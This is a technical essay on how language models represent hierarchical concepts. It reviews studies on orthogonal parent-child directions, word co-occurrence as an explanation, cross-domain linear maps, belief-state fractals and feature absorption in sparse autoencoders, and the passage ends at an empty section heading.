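Gemma's vocabulary is more than a hundred times larger than its number of dimensions, so whitening can't make all its token vectors perpendicular. But random vectors in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular anyway, so the same argument holds approximately.

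The triangles are even easier to explain, because any three points that don't lie on a line form one. In a space this large, almost any set of categories will form the corners of a similar figure. The two-dimensional plots also show the same words that the researchers used to fit the vectors, and with 2,048 dimensions the method can separate almost any hundred words, much as a probe can fit random labels.

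The emotions are a less convincing counterexample. In a discussion of *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique, a member of Park's team pointed out that its plot used the vectors for sadness and for emotions in general, so it contained no information about the vector for joy. When the vectors for joy and sadness were both estimated, the cosine between them was 0.22. The cosine between sadness and the step from joy to sadness was 0.68, far from the 0 expected for a true parent and child.

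The theory also predicts that the vectors for joy and sadness have a positive cosine, here 0.22. Both are kinds of emotion, so both vectors should contain the vector for "emotion", even though people usually think of joy and sadness as opposites. A text that ends in "she was overcome with" makes both words more likely. Golechha and colleagues objected that this geometry makes it awkward to steer a model, since pushing it away from sadness would not push it towards joy. One would have to use the difference between the two vectors.

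### Which tests can tell a real hierarchy from a made-up one

The same member of Park's team agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines. The published version has several more, but not all of them answer the objection. One replaces each parent with a randomly chosen concept, which moves the cosine far from 0. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the right angles are not merely a product of high dimensions. But in high dimensions, two unrelated vectors of equal length are almost perpendicular, so the vector from the first to the second has a cosine of about −0.71 with the first. Concepts that aren't nested will therefore fail this test whether or not they are meaningful, and bleggs and lants will pass it.

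Shuffling the vectors is a better control because it keeps the word lists nested but removes their meaning. The results for nouns in Gemma-2B were as follows.

| Measurement | Real vectors | Shuffled vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Projection of held-out words onto their concept's vector | near 1 | near 0 |
| Cosine between a parent and the step to its child, fitted on all words | near 0 | near 0 |
| The same cosine, with a separate random 70% of words for each concept | near 0 | about −0.2 |
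| Cosine between siblings such as "bird" and "mammal" | well above 0 | near 0 |

The second row confirms the critique that a meaningless hierarchy has the same right angles as a real one when the method uses all the words. Park and colleagues derive this result for random vectors in an appendix.

They regard the third row as evidence that the right angles reflect meaning after all. Drawing a separate 70% of the words for each concept means that the child's list no longer lies entirely inside the parent's. For simple averages of unrelated vectors, only the words in both samples contribute to the inner product between parent and child, so it is smaller than the parent's inner product with itself. The expected cosine is −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child and −0.19 if it has three times as many, which agrees with the shuffled result.

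Real words avoid the shortfall because the birds missing from one sample resemble the birds in it. This resemblance is a real property of the model, but the first row already measures it. When the members of a category resemble one another, nesting produces the right angle without any further contribution from the model. The held-out projections are therefore the most direct evidence, and they support a more modest claim than the original one: words in the same WordNet category share a component in Gemma's unembedding vectors, and this holds for categories at many levels of generality.

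The similarity between sibling categories is evidence about the hierarchy itself. "Bird" and "mammal" share no words, so nesting can't explain why their vectors are similar, and the similarity disappears in the shuffled control. A commenter's informal replication in the discussion of *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* fits the same pattern. Words drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary still formed corners, but these lay closer to the center than the corners for the animal categories. The vector lengths therefore carry some information, although the right angles and shapes do not.

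Park and colleagues also warn that this whitening method only makes sense at the final layer, where the model multiplies activations by unembedding vectors. None of these tests shows that a model uses the shared component in its computation. Sakata and colleagues found that edits sometimes failed even where the reading test succeeded.

### Words that appear together

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, proposed that related words share components because of how often words appear near each other in text. Words close together in WordNet, such as "tree" and "plant", appear near each other more often than words further apart, such as "tree" and "organism".

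They measured this with a quantity that compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

P(i, j) is the probability that a pair of neighboring words consists of i and j, and P(i) and P(j) are the probabilities of the individual words. M is 0 for two words that appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, 1 for words that do so three times as often, and never more than 2. Using the English Wikipedia, Nava and Wyart counted pairs of nouns within 16 nouns of each other and gave closer pairs more weight. On average, M fell roughly exponentially with the distance d between two words in the WordNet tree:

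f(d) = 1.967 · exp(−1.235 d)

This matters for word vectors because of an older result about word2vec, a 2013 method that learns a vector for each word from the words around it. The vectors it learns are approximately the leading eigenvectors of a table like M, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. An eigenvector here is a pattern of weights over the words that changes only in size when multiplied by M, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it changes. Patterns with large eigenvalues account for most of the spread among the word vectors. When the vectors have too few dimensions for every pattern, the ones with small eigenvalues drop out first.

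For example, in a tree of seven words, "organism" is at the top, with "plant" and "animal" below it. "Flower" and "tree" are kinds of plant, and "bird" and "fish" are kinds of animal. The distance between two words is the number of steps between them along the branches, so "flower" is 1 from "plant", 2 from "tree" and 4 from "bird". The formula gives 1.97 for a word with itself, 0.57 at distance 1, 0.17 at distance 2, 0.05 at distance 3 and 0.01 at distance 4.

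The pattern that separates flowers from trees is +1 for "flower", −1 for "tree" and 0 for the rest. Multiplying it by M gives "flower" the value f(0) − f(2) = 1.97 − 0.17 = 1.80 and "tree" the value −1.80. Every other word is equally far from "flower" and "tree", so the two contributions cancel and its value stays 0. The result is the original pattern multiplied by 1.80, so its eigenvalue is 1.80. By symmetry, the pattern that separates birds from fish has the same eigenvalue.

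The pattern that separates plants from animals has weights of 0.45 for "plant" and 0.39 for "flower" and "tree", the same weights with a minus sign for the animals, and 0 for "organism". For "plant", multiplying by M gives

0.45 × 1.97 + 2 × 0.39 × 0.57 − 0.45 × 0.17 − 2 × 0.39 × 0.05 ≈ 1.21

which is about 2.7 times the original 0.45. The other words grow by the same factor, so the eigenvalue is about 2.7. It is larger than 1.80 because "flower" and "tree" are on the same side as "plant" and reinforce it, while the animals, which pull the other way, are too far off to have much effect. In the narrower split, "flower" has no allies.

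The largest eigenvalue in this tree is 3.5, for a pattern in which all seven words have the same sign, so it doesn't separate any branches. The split between plants and animals comes next, then the two finer splits. The last three eigenvalues, 1.7, 1.2 and 1.1, belong to patterns that contrast words of different rank. The eigenvalues 1.80 and 1.73 are so close that irregularities in real text could easily mix their patterns.

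Nava and Wyart proved that the splits go from broad to fine in any regular tree where M is positive and decreases with distance. The proof relies on the fact that the table for a small branch is one corner of the table for a larger branch, and enlarging such a table can't reduce its largest eigenvalue. WordNet is not regular, so the theorem is an approximation for real words.

### How well the prediction fits word2vec and Gemma

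To test the prediction on many trees, Nava and Wyart selected words with a clear main meaning that also appear as single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary. From these words they sampled small trees of 15 nodes, in which every word above the bottom row has two children. They compared the leading k eigenvectors predicted by f with those calculated from real word vectors:

g(k) = (1/k) ‖U_kᵀ V_k‖²

U_k contains the k actual eigenvectors and V_k the k predicted ones. The score is 1 when the two sets span the same space, and about k/15 when one of them is random. It compares whole sets because patterns with equal eigenvalues, like the two finer splits above, can mix without changing the geometry.

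Word2vec-style vectors scored well above shuffled vectors. This is a fairly easy test, because Nava and Wyart built these vectors directly from M, and the formula for f is a fit to averages of the same table. The result mainly shows that averages over distance capture enough of the real table to preserve the order of the splits.

Gemma is a harder case because its vectors come from training a transformer to predict the next token on much more text. Its unembedding vectors also matched the predicted patterns far better than shuffled ones did. The result held under a stricter control that kept each tree's 15 vectors and changed only which word had which vector. It also held without whitening, as long as the researchers subtracted the average vector. Whitening and high dimensions are therefore not enough to explain this match, although they were enough to explain the right angles. In the middle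 layers of Gemma and of a small Llama model, the match was much weaker but still above the baselines.

The small number of trees is a limitation, as only 21 WordNet concepts had enough suitable words below them for a 15-node tree. With seven-node trees, the number rose to 144, and most of these still scored above the stricter control.

To study the right angles, Nava and Wyart then constructed artificial word vectors from f alone, with no language model, and ran the procedure of Park and colleagues on them, including the separate 70% samples. The steps from parent to child were again nearly perpendicular to the parent, and held-out words projected onto their concept's vector more strongly than random words did. The results varied more than Gemma's but had the same overall form. The angles were not exactly 90 degrees even in this noiseless setting, whereas the theory of Park and colleagues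 attributes any deviation to imperfect training.

On this basis, they concluded that the geometry need not reflect any mechanism specific to hierarchies. Learning which words occur together is enough to produce the tree, because text mentions related things together.

I would not be surprised if this explanation turned out to be most of the story, but it has limits.

 

The artificial vectors show that co-occurrence is sufficient to produce the pattern, but they don't prove that it is the cause in Gemma. The direct test would be to train a language model on text in which related words appear together less often than usual, but nobody in this debate has done so. Nava and Wyart also write that the organization may be useful to the model "but is not driven by it", though their experiments don't test whether it is useful. A network could learn the tree from co-occurrence and then rely on it,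 and interventions on the network could test whether it does.

The two accounts also make different predictions. The theory of Park and colleagues predicts right angles whatever the relative sizes of the splits, but doesn't predict which split should dominate. The co-occurrence account does predict an order, and Gemma shows that order, which is some evidence for the account.

### Why broad distinctions might come first in training

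Eigenvalues may also determine when a network learns a distinction. The classic argument comes from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019), who studied simple networks with no nonlinear steps, trained to predict the properties of items such as plants and animals. In a network with two layers of weights, the strength a of a distinction grows at a rate proportional to

a · (s − a)

where s is its final strength, which depends on how much of the pattern in the data it accounts for. When a is tiny, growth is slow, because each layer can only improve in proportion to what the other already passes on. Growth then accelerates and levels off as a approaches s. The result is a long plateau followed by a sudden rise, and the time until the rise is roughly proportional to 1/s.

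Broad distinctions have larger values of s because they affect more items at once. If the same rule applied to the seven-word tree, with eigenvalues in place of s, a network that learned to separate plants from animals after 1,000 steps would take about 1,500 steps to separate flowers from trees. Nava and Wyart note that the original theory concerns networks that receive the correct properties during training and doesn't describe the statistics of text.

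*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the argument to next-word prediction. With small starting weights and a low learning rate, a simplified model learns its k-th strongest distinction at a time proportional to 1/σ_k, where σ_k is the strength of that distinction at the end of training. The simplification is considerable, since the model's activations can take any value and aren't computed from text. But a two-layer transformer trained on natural language also learned to separate animals from plants before it learned more specific features.

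Results from larger models are harder to compare. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to examine an English and Japanese model at successive points in training, and found what looks like the reverse order, with specific concepts appearing before general ones. Latents first responded to seemingly random tokens, then to individual tokens, and only later did latents for broader concepts become common. The classification is based on 100 sampled latents at each point. It also measures how wide a range of text activates a single latent, which is different from when the model first distinguishes broad categories. A model could separate animals from plants early in training, through a slight shift in the same direction across many word vectors, well before any single latent responded to animals in general.

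Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to track latents for school subjects through the training of Pythia-12B, an open model, in *The Birth of Knowledge*. Fewer than 3% of these latents were active in the first 1,000 steps. Activity then rose unevenly, gaining 56 percentage points between steps 30,000 and 40,000, and exceeded 99% by the end. Latents for physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy showed some activity from the start, while those for history, biology, chemistry and business stayed at zero until about step 10,000. These subjects are all at the same level of the hierarchy, so the study doesn't test whether broad concepts precede narrow ones. The sparse autoencoder was also trained on the final model, so its latents would have missed the same information if the early model stored it along other directions.

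A different kind of hierarchy gives a clearly different order. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a transformer trained on an artificial language in which small units combine into larger ones, as words combine into phrases. The loss fell in steps, and the model learned the rules for the smallest units first. According to earlier work on this kind of language, the amount of text needed to learn the rules at level ℓ grows as

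v · m^(ℓ+1)

where v is the number of symbols and m the number of ways to expand each one. With m = 4, each level up needs four times as much text.

The two orders are compatible because both run from strong statistical signals to weak ones. The broadest split in a classification involves the most words and has the strongest signal. In a grammar, links between neighboring units are strong and links between distant units are faint. Ordinary text contains both kinds of structure, so a network trained on it may learn "animal" before "owl" while also learning short phrases before long sentences. None of these studies tracked how a full-size language model learns a WordNet-style tree during training, so they don't show whether the order found in the two-layer transformer holds at scale.

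## Whether the same pattern recurs across domains and scales

If a language model arranges concepts by generality, the same arrangement may recur in other domains or at other levels. This is the most literal meaning of a correspondence between levels. It is hard to establish because researchers must measure two structures separately before comparing them.

### A separate map for every step up

Sakata and colleagues designed their method for this kind of comparison. They assembled hierarchies in five domains: places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics. The largest, for places, has almost 28,000 cities under 263 countries and territories, and the one for people has 224 names under 35 occupations. For each model, they kept only the children whose parent it could identify in a multiple-choice question, so the results cover only relationships the model had already learned.

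For each domain, and for each step between neighboring levels, they fitted a separate linear map:

R(s) = W s + b

In Llama 3.1 8B, s is the child's activation at layer 12, and R(s) should approximate the parent's activation at layer 21. W is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the parent's activation would change after a tiny change to each number in the child's. Sakata and colleagues averaged this table over eight examples, and repeated the whole procedure with five random choices of examples.

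Running the map backwards from the parent's activation o gives the parent's direction:

v = W†(o − b)

W† is an approximate inverse of W. The method averages v over the examples with the same parent and scales the result to length 1. Because this direction comes from the parent's activation, the method can produce a direction for a country whose cities were not used to fit the map.

They compared the learned maps with the plain average of the children's activations and with a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. The classifier's training data included some of the test data because it can't predict a label it has never seen. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on the reading test ("reading") and the intervention ("editing").

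| Domain | Reading: map | Reading: classifier | Reading: average | Editing: map | Editing: classifier | Editing: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 68% | 55% | 41% | 67% | 58% | 42% |
| Research topics | 52% | 36% | 29% | 35% | 20% | 5% |
| People | 89% | 63% | 47% | 65% | 32% | 10% |
| Organizations | 93% | 72% | 35% | 57% | 35% | 7% |
| Organisms | 72% | 55% | 44% | 57% | 28% | 18% |

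These figures come from multiple-choice prompts, where the learned maps did best everywhere, but the size of their lead depends on the prompt. Sakata and colleagues also tried plain sentences, such as "Osaka is part of", after five examples of the same form. With these prompts, the success rate for edits on people using simple averages rose from 10% to 70%, compared with 92% for the learned maps. In Qwen3 14B, averages beat the maps on places and organisms. The same change of prompt raised that model's success rate for edits on organisms from 12% to 47%, so the 12% figure is weaker evidence about how the model represents organisms than it first seemed.

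The method worked best when W† kept only about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose activations have 3,072 to 5,120. Sakata and colleagues conclude that a model concentrates hierarchical information in a small subspace. Another explanation is that inverting a matrix amplifies its weakest directions. If W shrinks a direction to a hundredth of its size, the inverse multiplies it by a hundred, along with any error from having only eight examples. Dropping the weakest directions would then help even if they held useful information. One could test the conclusion more directly by deleting the retained dimensions from the activations and checking whether the model can still name the parent.

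### Reading transfers between domains, but editing mostly fails

To see whether domains share a representation, Sakata and colleagues fitted maps on one domain and tested them on another. Reading scores stayed fairly high for many combinations. Editing worked best within a domain, and its success rate fell sharply across domains, almost to zero for some pairs.

This result could mean that hierarchies have something in common across subjects, or only that related activations already resemble each other. The activation for Babe Ruth probably resembles the one for "baseball player", since the model has added related information to both. Any map that roughly preserves such resemblances, including one fitted on cities, would match many children to their parents. Comparing the fitted map with one that copies the activation unchanged, or with a random map of the same rank, would distinguish these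 explanations.

The editing results suggest that the directions the model relies on differ between domains. A comparison of the maps themselves points the same way. A rank-r map W responds to an r-dimensional set of directions in the child's activation. If the columns of V_A and V_B are perpendicular unit vectors spanning these sets for two domains, their overlap is

overlap(A, B) = (1/r) ‖V_Aᵀ V_B‖²

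The overlap is 1 for identical sets and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random sets of 160 dimensions in a space of 4,096 would have an overlap of about 0.04. Sakata and colleagues found consistently lower overlap between domains than within them.

Levels within a domain differ too. In *言語モデルに線形に内在する階層的概念*, an earlier conference paper in Japanese that was not peer-reviewed, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) applied maps from one depth to another in four domains in Llama 3 8B. For steps near the top of a hierarchy, such as region to continent, reading worked well whichever depth the map came from. Edits were usually strongest when the two depths matched, and a mismatch weakened them more at lower levels. The maps for lower steps also had little in common with those for upper ones.

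So the model doesn't seem to represent "is part of" as one operation it can apply to Tokyo, then to Japan, then to Eastern Asia. The paper describes the information as local to each depth and domain, and rules out a single universal axis. This fits the editing results well, although an edit could also fail because the map is slightly inaccurate, which is likely for a map fitted on eight examples from another domain.

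### Comparing the shape of places with the shape of people

Two domains could use different directions and still arrange their concepts in the same way. Sakata and colleagues regard this shared arrangement as their main result. When they plotted the parent directions in two dimensions, directions from the same branch tended to group together. For example, Africa was separate from Asia. Within a branch, the leading dimensions often separated the levels.

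Testing this is awkward because Tokyo has no counterpart among athletes, so the two sets can't be matched point by point. Sakata and colleagues used persistent homology, a technique from topology that describes a cloud of points without labels. The method places a ball of radius ε around every point and increases ε. As the balls grow, they touch, and separate points merge into groups. Sometimes a ring of balls encloses a hole that later closes. The method records the radii at which each group or hole appears and disappears, and the list of these pairs is the cloud's persistence diagram. The Wasserstein distance between two diagrams measures how far the entries of one must move to turn it into the other.

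The average distance was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and a baseline. The baselines were random vectors and the activations of nouns from four text collections: programming questions, business reviews, film reviews and a general sample of American English.

The comparison isn't fair because the two kinds of points were processed differently. The baseline points came straight from the layer. Each hierarchical point had passed through a learned map that keeps only about 160 dimensions, and was an average over the examples with the same parent. Sakata and colleagues also scaled the hierarchical points to length 1, and they don't state whether they did the same for the baselines.

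Each of these steps can change a persistence diagram. Equilateral triangles with sides of length 1 and 10 have the same shape, but the balls around their vertices meet at radii of 0.5 and 5, so their diagrams differ. If the baseline points kept their original lengths, much of the gap between 1.88 and 4.87 could come from size alone. The maps matter even when the lengths are equal, because distances between points vary more after a low-rank map. Cosines between random directions typically differ from zero by about 0.08 in 160 dimensions, compared with 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions.

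A better baseline would send nouns from film reviews through the same maps, average them in groups and scale them in the same way. An even better one would assign cities to countries at random and run the whole procedure on the resulting false hierarchies. If these resembled one another as closely as the real ones do, the similarity would come from the method.

Even a fair test would show less than a shared hierarchy, because persistent homology ignores labels. It can detect that two point clouds have similar clumps, but not that countries in one correspond to occupations in the other. The domains would also look alike if related words appear together in similar ways throughout the tree. The domains may well share an arrangement, but the figures of 1.88 and 4.87 are weak evidence for it.

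### Three scales of sparse autoencoder latents

A pattern could also recur at different scales within one model. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) treated the directions that sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2b assign to their latents as points, and searched for structure among them at small, middle and large scales.

At the small scale, Li and colleagues looked for parallelograms. In the classic example, the vector from "man" to "woman" roughly equals the vector from "king" to "queen". If the two vectors are parallel but differ in length, the figure is a trapezoid, which Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern might form. Li and colleagues calculated the difference between every pair of points and clustered similar differences. If the model had a direction for "capital of", all the steps from country to capital should have ended up in one cluster.

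This search found "mostly noise". The next test used the model's own activations in an early layer, for pairs of words with known relations, but the candidate figures were still usually far from parallelograms. One reason was that the differences between paired words varied most with the length of the words' last tokens, which has nothing to do with capitals.

To remove such distractions, Li and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis, which finds a projection that brings pairs with the same relation close together and moves different relations apart. The figures became much cleaner. But the method uses the relation labels to choose the projection, so it would probably produce some improvement for any labels, just as a probe can learn random ones. Testing the projection on word pairs it hadn't seen would show how much of the improvement is real. As it stands, the result shows that parallelograms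 may be hidden in one model's activations, but it offers little support for parallelograms among the latents, where the search began.

The evidence at the middle scale is much stronger. Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which of about 16,000 latents at layer 12 were active in each block of 256 tokens. For any two latents they calculated the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation for yes-or-no data:

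φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √((m₁₁ + m₁₀)(m₀₁ + m₀₀)(m₁₁ + m₀₁)(m₁₀ + m₀₀))

m₁₁ counts the blocks in which both latents were active, and m₀₀ counts those in which neither was. The other two count the blocks in which only one was active. They then grouped the latents by these coefficients, without using the latents' directions. With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. With three, the English group mostly split into one active on chat and dialogue and one active on scientific papers.

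Li and colleagues tested in two ways whether latents in the same group also pointed in similar directions. They grouped the latents again by the cosines between their directions and measured how well the two groupings agreed, and they trained a classifier to predict a latent's group from its direction. As controls, they shuffled the labels of the second grouping and replaced the real directions with random ones. The results were 954 and 74 standard deviations above these controls, respectively.

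These numbers show that latents active in the same documents tend to have related directions. They don't measure how strong the tendency is, because with thousands of latents even a modest effect lies many standard deviations from chance. They also don't explain it. When a model reads computer code, every activation may contain a shared component for "this is code", and a sparse autoencoder could split that component among many latents. The groups would then reflect how the autoencoder divides one broad feature.

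At the large scale, Li and colleagues asked whether the whole cloud of directions is round, with equal spread in every direction. It isn't. They sorted the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix, which measure the spread along successive perpendicular axes, and found that the hundred largest fell off roughly as a power law:

λ(k) ∝ k^(−α)

At layer 12, α was 0.47, so the largest eigenvalue would be about nine times the hundredth. At layers 0 and 24, α was about 0.25, which gives a ratio of about three. Li and colleagues speculate that middle layers may squeeze information into fewer dimensions. They also measured how clustered the cloud was by comparing it with a Gaussian cloud of the same spread. Their account of this comparison is contradictory, because their definition gives a more clustered cloud a higher score, yet they describe the middle layers as especially clustered and as having reduced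 scores.

"The Geometry of Concepts" likens the shape of a point cloud of sparse autoencoder features to a "fractal cucumber" because its eigenvalues roughly follow a power law. In a power law, the eigenvalues fall by the same factor from the 1st to the 10th as from the 10th to the 100th, so the curve looks alike at different scales in that limited sense. But the eigenvalues describe only the proportions of an ellipsoid, which doesn't contain smaller copies of itself.

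The paper therefore reports a different structure at each of three scales: parallelograms of four words, groups of latents that are active together, and a stretched cloud. A test for recurrence would apply the same measurement at several scales, for instance by dividing the code group into smaller groups and checking whether they relate to one another as the large groups do.

Apollo Research's post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* gives a reason to doubt that one pattern will cover every domain and scale. It argues that someone who knew all of a model's features and when each was active, but not their directions, would still lack information important to how the model works. The best example is Engels and colleagues' finding that the days of the week lie on a circle in order. A list of seven features would leave out the circle, and so would a tree of general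 and specific concepts, because no day is a more specific version of another.

According to the post, a theory of these arrangements might supplement or replace superposition, but it is also plausible that researchers will end up with a "hodge-podge" of separate explanations. The post also suggests that clusters could form in a space that has no special directions for them. If a space placed sentences by similarity of meaning, a sentence about blue boats would lie near sentences about other blue things and near sentences about other boats. Clusters for "blue" and "boat" would appear because the world contains many sentences about each. The groups that Li and colleagues found could have arisen this way.

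### A fractal that theory predicts

In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues reported a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself and whose exact form can be predicted from theory before looking inside the network. They trained transformers on sequences from Mess3, a hidden Markov model with three hidden states. The process moves randomly among these states and emits a token with each move, and the network receives only the tokens.

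An observer who knows the rules of the process can't see its current state but can calculate how probable each state is, given the tokens so far. These probabilities form the belief state. The term comes from probability theory and doesn't imply that a network believes anything. Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. When a token z arrives, the belief b becomes

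b′ = b T(z) / (b T(z) **1**)

The entry in row i and column j of the table T(z) is the probability that the process, if in state i, moves to state j and emits z. **1** is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Take a made-up process with states A, B and C. At each step it stays where it is with probability 0.6 and moves to each other state with probability 0.2. It then emits the name of its new state with probability 0.8 and each of the other names with probability 0.1. At the start, every state has probability 1/3. After the token A, the belief is (0.80, 0.10, 0.10). The second token then gives, for example:

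| Tokens so far | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| B, then B | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| C, then B | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.19 |

All these points lie near the B corner because B came last. Within that corner, they repeat the layout of the whole triangle. The sequence that began with A lies towards A, the one that began with C lies towards C, and the one with two Bs is closest to the corner. Adding an earlier token would split each point into three, arranged the same way.

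This holds for sequences of any length. Let S be the set of beliefs after all possible long sequences, and let f_A, f_B and f_C be the updates for the three tokens. Since every sequence ends in one of the three,

S = f_A(S) ∪ f_B(S) ∪ f_C(S)

Each update turns the triangle into a smaller, slightly distorted one. In the example, each new triangle is between four and six times narrower than the old one, and the three new triangles don't overlap. S therefore consists of three smaller copies of itself, each made of three still smaller copies, and so on. The fractal results from applying the same few rules at every step, and deriving it doesn't involve the network.

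Shai and colleagues looked for the predicted fractal in a transformer by recording its activations at every position for all inputs. They found a two-dimensional subspace in which the activations formed a figure closely resembling the fractal. One fixed linear map takes every activation to its place in the triangle. Closer matches were associated with lower prediction error.

Good prediction partly guarantees this result. In the made-up process, if p is the current probability of state A, the probability that the next token is A works out at

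0.24 + 0.28 p

The same formula holds for B and C, so the correct next-token probabilities form the same fractal at 28% of its size. Any network that predicts well will produce this smaller fractal in its output. Finding the fractal in the activations is a stronger result, because the output probabilities are not a linear function of the final activation, but it isn't surprising.

The theory makes the stronger claim that a transformer minimizing its next-token error must represent the probabilities of the entire future sequence (*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, 2025). A process like the one above can't test this, because its belief state and its next-token probabilities carry the same information. Testing it requires two belief states that give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens. If the network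 represents these states differently, it is representing more than its next prediction.

The same paper addresses how a transformer could compute beliefs, given that the update rule carries the belief forward one token at a time while a transformer processes all positions in parallel. It interprets attention as moving information within the triangle of beliefs, so that the layers gradually build up the correct point, and it derives what the activations should look like on the way. It also reports that researchers have found the final geometry in recurrent networks, which do carry a state forward from token to token. The geometry therefore appears to depend more on the data than on the architecture.

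Size within this fractal corresponds to how long ago a token occurred. The last token determines which of the three large copies a point belongs to, the token before it determines the smaller copy within that one, and so on. Size does not reflect generality or complexity, since state A is no more abstract than a sequence of tokens ending in A. The differences made by tokens more than a few positions back are so small that any noise in a network's activations would blur them, so one can expect to see only a few levels of the pattern.

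The prediction is difficult to extend to ordinary text because English has no known list of hidden states, so nobody can calculate the figure that a language model's activations should match. Any such list would be enormous, and the triangle would become a shape with one corner for every state. The derivation in *Constrained belief updates* also assumes that the process is stationary, with the same statistics throughout, but the statistics of a document change from one part to another. A more practical test would be to give a large pretrained model sequences from a known process, such as Mess3, in its prompt. Researchers could then calculate the expected fractal and look for it in the activations, with shuffled belief states as a control. They could also move an activation from one point of the figure to another and check whether the next-token probabilities change by the predicted amount.

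## What sparse autoencoders show about general and specific features

Nobody has a list of hidden states for English, so researchers need another way to find out which concepts a language model represents. Probes and parent directions only test concepts that a researcher has already chosen, such as countries or kinds of animal. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces its own list, which could help show whether a network has one feature for "dog" and another for "labrador". However, the list also depends on the SAE's training objective, and this affects general concepts most.

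### Why one merged latent is cheaper than two

The objective of an SAE, reconstruction error plus a penalty, can be written out latent by latent. Training minimizes the average of

‖x − b − Σ z(j) d(j)‖² + λ Σ z(j)

Here x is the activation, d(j) is the direction of latent j, z(j) is its weight, and b is a constant vector. The weights can't be negative. The last term is the L1 penalty. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise training could bring the penalty close to zero by stretching the directions and shrinking the weights. Many newer SAEs instead use the TopK rule, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest weights for each activation, for instance 64.

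Suppose a network represents "dog" along a direction p and the distinctive part of "labrador" along a perpendicular direction c, both of length 1. The activation for a labrador is then p + c. An SAE with one latent for each direction reconstructs it exactly with two weights of 1, for an L1 total of 2. An SAE with a latent along the diagonal, (p + c)/√2, also reconstructs it exactly, with a single weight of √2, for an L1 total of about 1.41. The L1 penalty therefore favors the merged latent. Under the TopK rule, the merged latent uses one of the k places instead of two.

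Merging works here because every labrador is a dog, so c never appears without p. If c stood for "outdoors", some inputs would contain c without p. An SAE with only p and the diagonal would have to subtract p to reconstruct those inputs, which it can't do because negative weights aren't allowed. For dogs and labradors, the sparsest exact dictionary therefore has one latent for labradors and one for all other dogs, and no latent that fires on every dog.

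### Splitting and absorption

Bricken and colleagues found the first well-known sign of this problem in 2023, when they trained SAEs of different sizes on the same language model. A small SAE had a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger one had separate latents for digits in base64, letters in base64, and base64 that encodes ordinary characters. Researchers call this feature splitting. The network might have only the specific features, but a network with a general base64 feature could produce the same result.

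In feature absorption, the general latent still exists but fails to fire on some tokens that have the feature. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) demonstrated this with first letters, which are known for every token. It found latents that seemed to mean "starts with S" but didn't fire on some words that do. For example, such a latent may not fire on "short" because the SAE has a more specific latent for that word, whose direction already contains the "starts with S" component. Making the SAE larger made the problem worse.

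The first-letter test is now part of a standard benchmark, which measures how much of the first-letter information in the SAE's latents is missed by a single latent. Because of this gap, someone who reads the latent as the network's own feature would conclude that the network doesn't represent the first letter of "short", although a probe could still read it from the activation. Switching off the latent would also fail to remove the concept for any of the absorbed words.

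### Why training removes nested latents

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, showed that absorption and splitting both follow from the objective. The proof gives a condition that every optimal set of latents must meet. To state it for two latents, rescale the weight of the second one as

u = (z₂ − average of z₂) / average of z₂

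so that u is −1 whenever the second latent is silent. Now look only at the inputs on which the first latent is silent. The cosine between the two directions, with its sign reversed, must lie within the range that u covers on those inputs.

If the first latent is "dog" and the second is "labrador", then "labrador" is inactive whenever "dog" is. On those inputs u for "labrador" is always −1, so the cosine has to be 1. The two latents would have to point in the same direction, so an optimal SAE can't contain a parent and a child as separate latents. This restriction doesn't apply to siblings. If "labrador" and "poodle" are each active on 20% of inputs with a constant weight, then u for "poodle" is sometimes −1 and sometimes 4 when "labrador" is inactive. That range includes every possible cosine, so the pair is stable at any angle.

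Splitting solves the problem by giving each breed its own latent, which makes the latents mutually exclusive. Absorption solves it by making the "dog" latent fire only on dogs that no specific latent covers. Dorrell therefore describes absorption as a form of splitting with a leftover category.

Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small. Among 3,700 latents, or about 14 million pairs, no pair violated it on web text like the SAE's training data. Violations did appear on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and they tended to be nested. For example, a latent that responded to French loan words in English fired widely on French text, including every time a latent for words like "as" fired. The SAE therefore avoids nested latents only on familiar text, as one would expect if training had removed them. Their absence there does not show whether the network's own features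 are nested. The proof covers an ideal SAE that finds the best weights for every activation. A real SAE computes them in a single simple step, so the GPT-2 test is important evidence that the result carries over.

A very small SAE has this problem too. If it has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", the optimal "dog" direction tilts towards the labrador component, even if the network stores the two at right angles. The "dog" latent then contains part of what distinguishes labradors from other dogs.

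### When the children disappear instead

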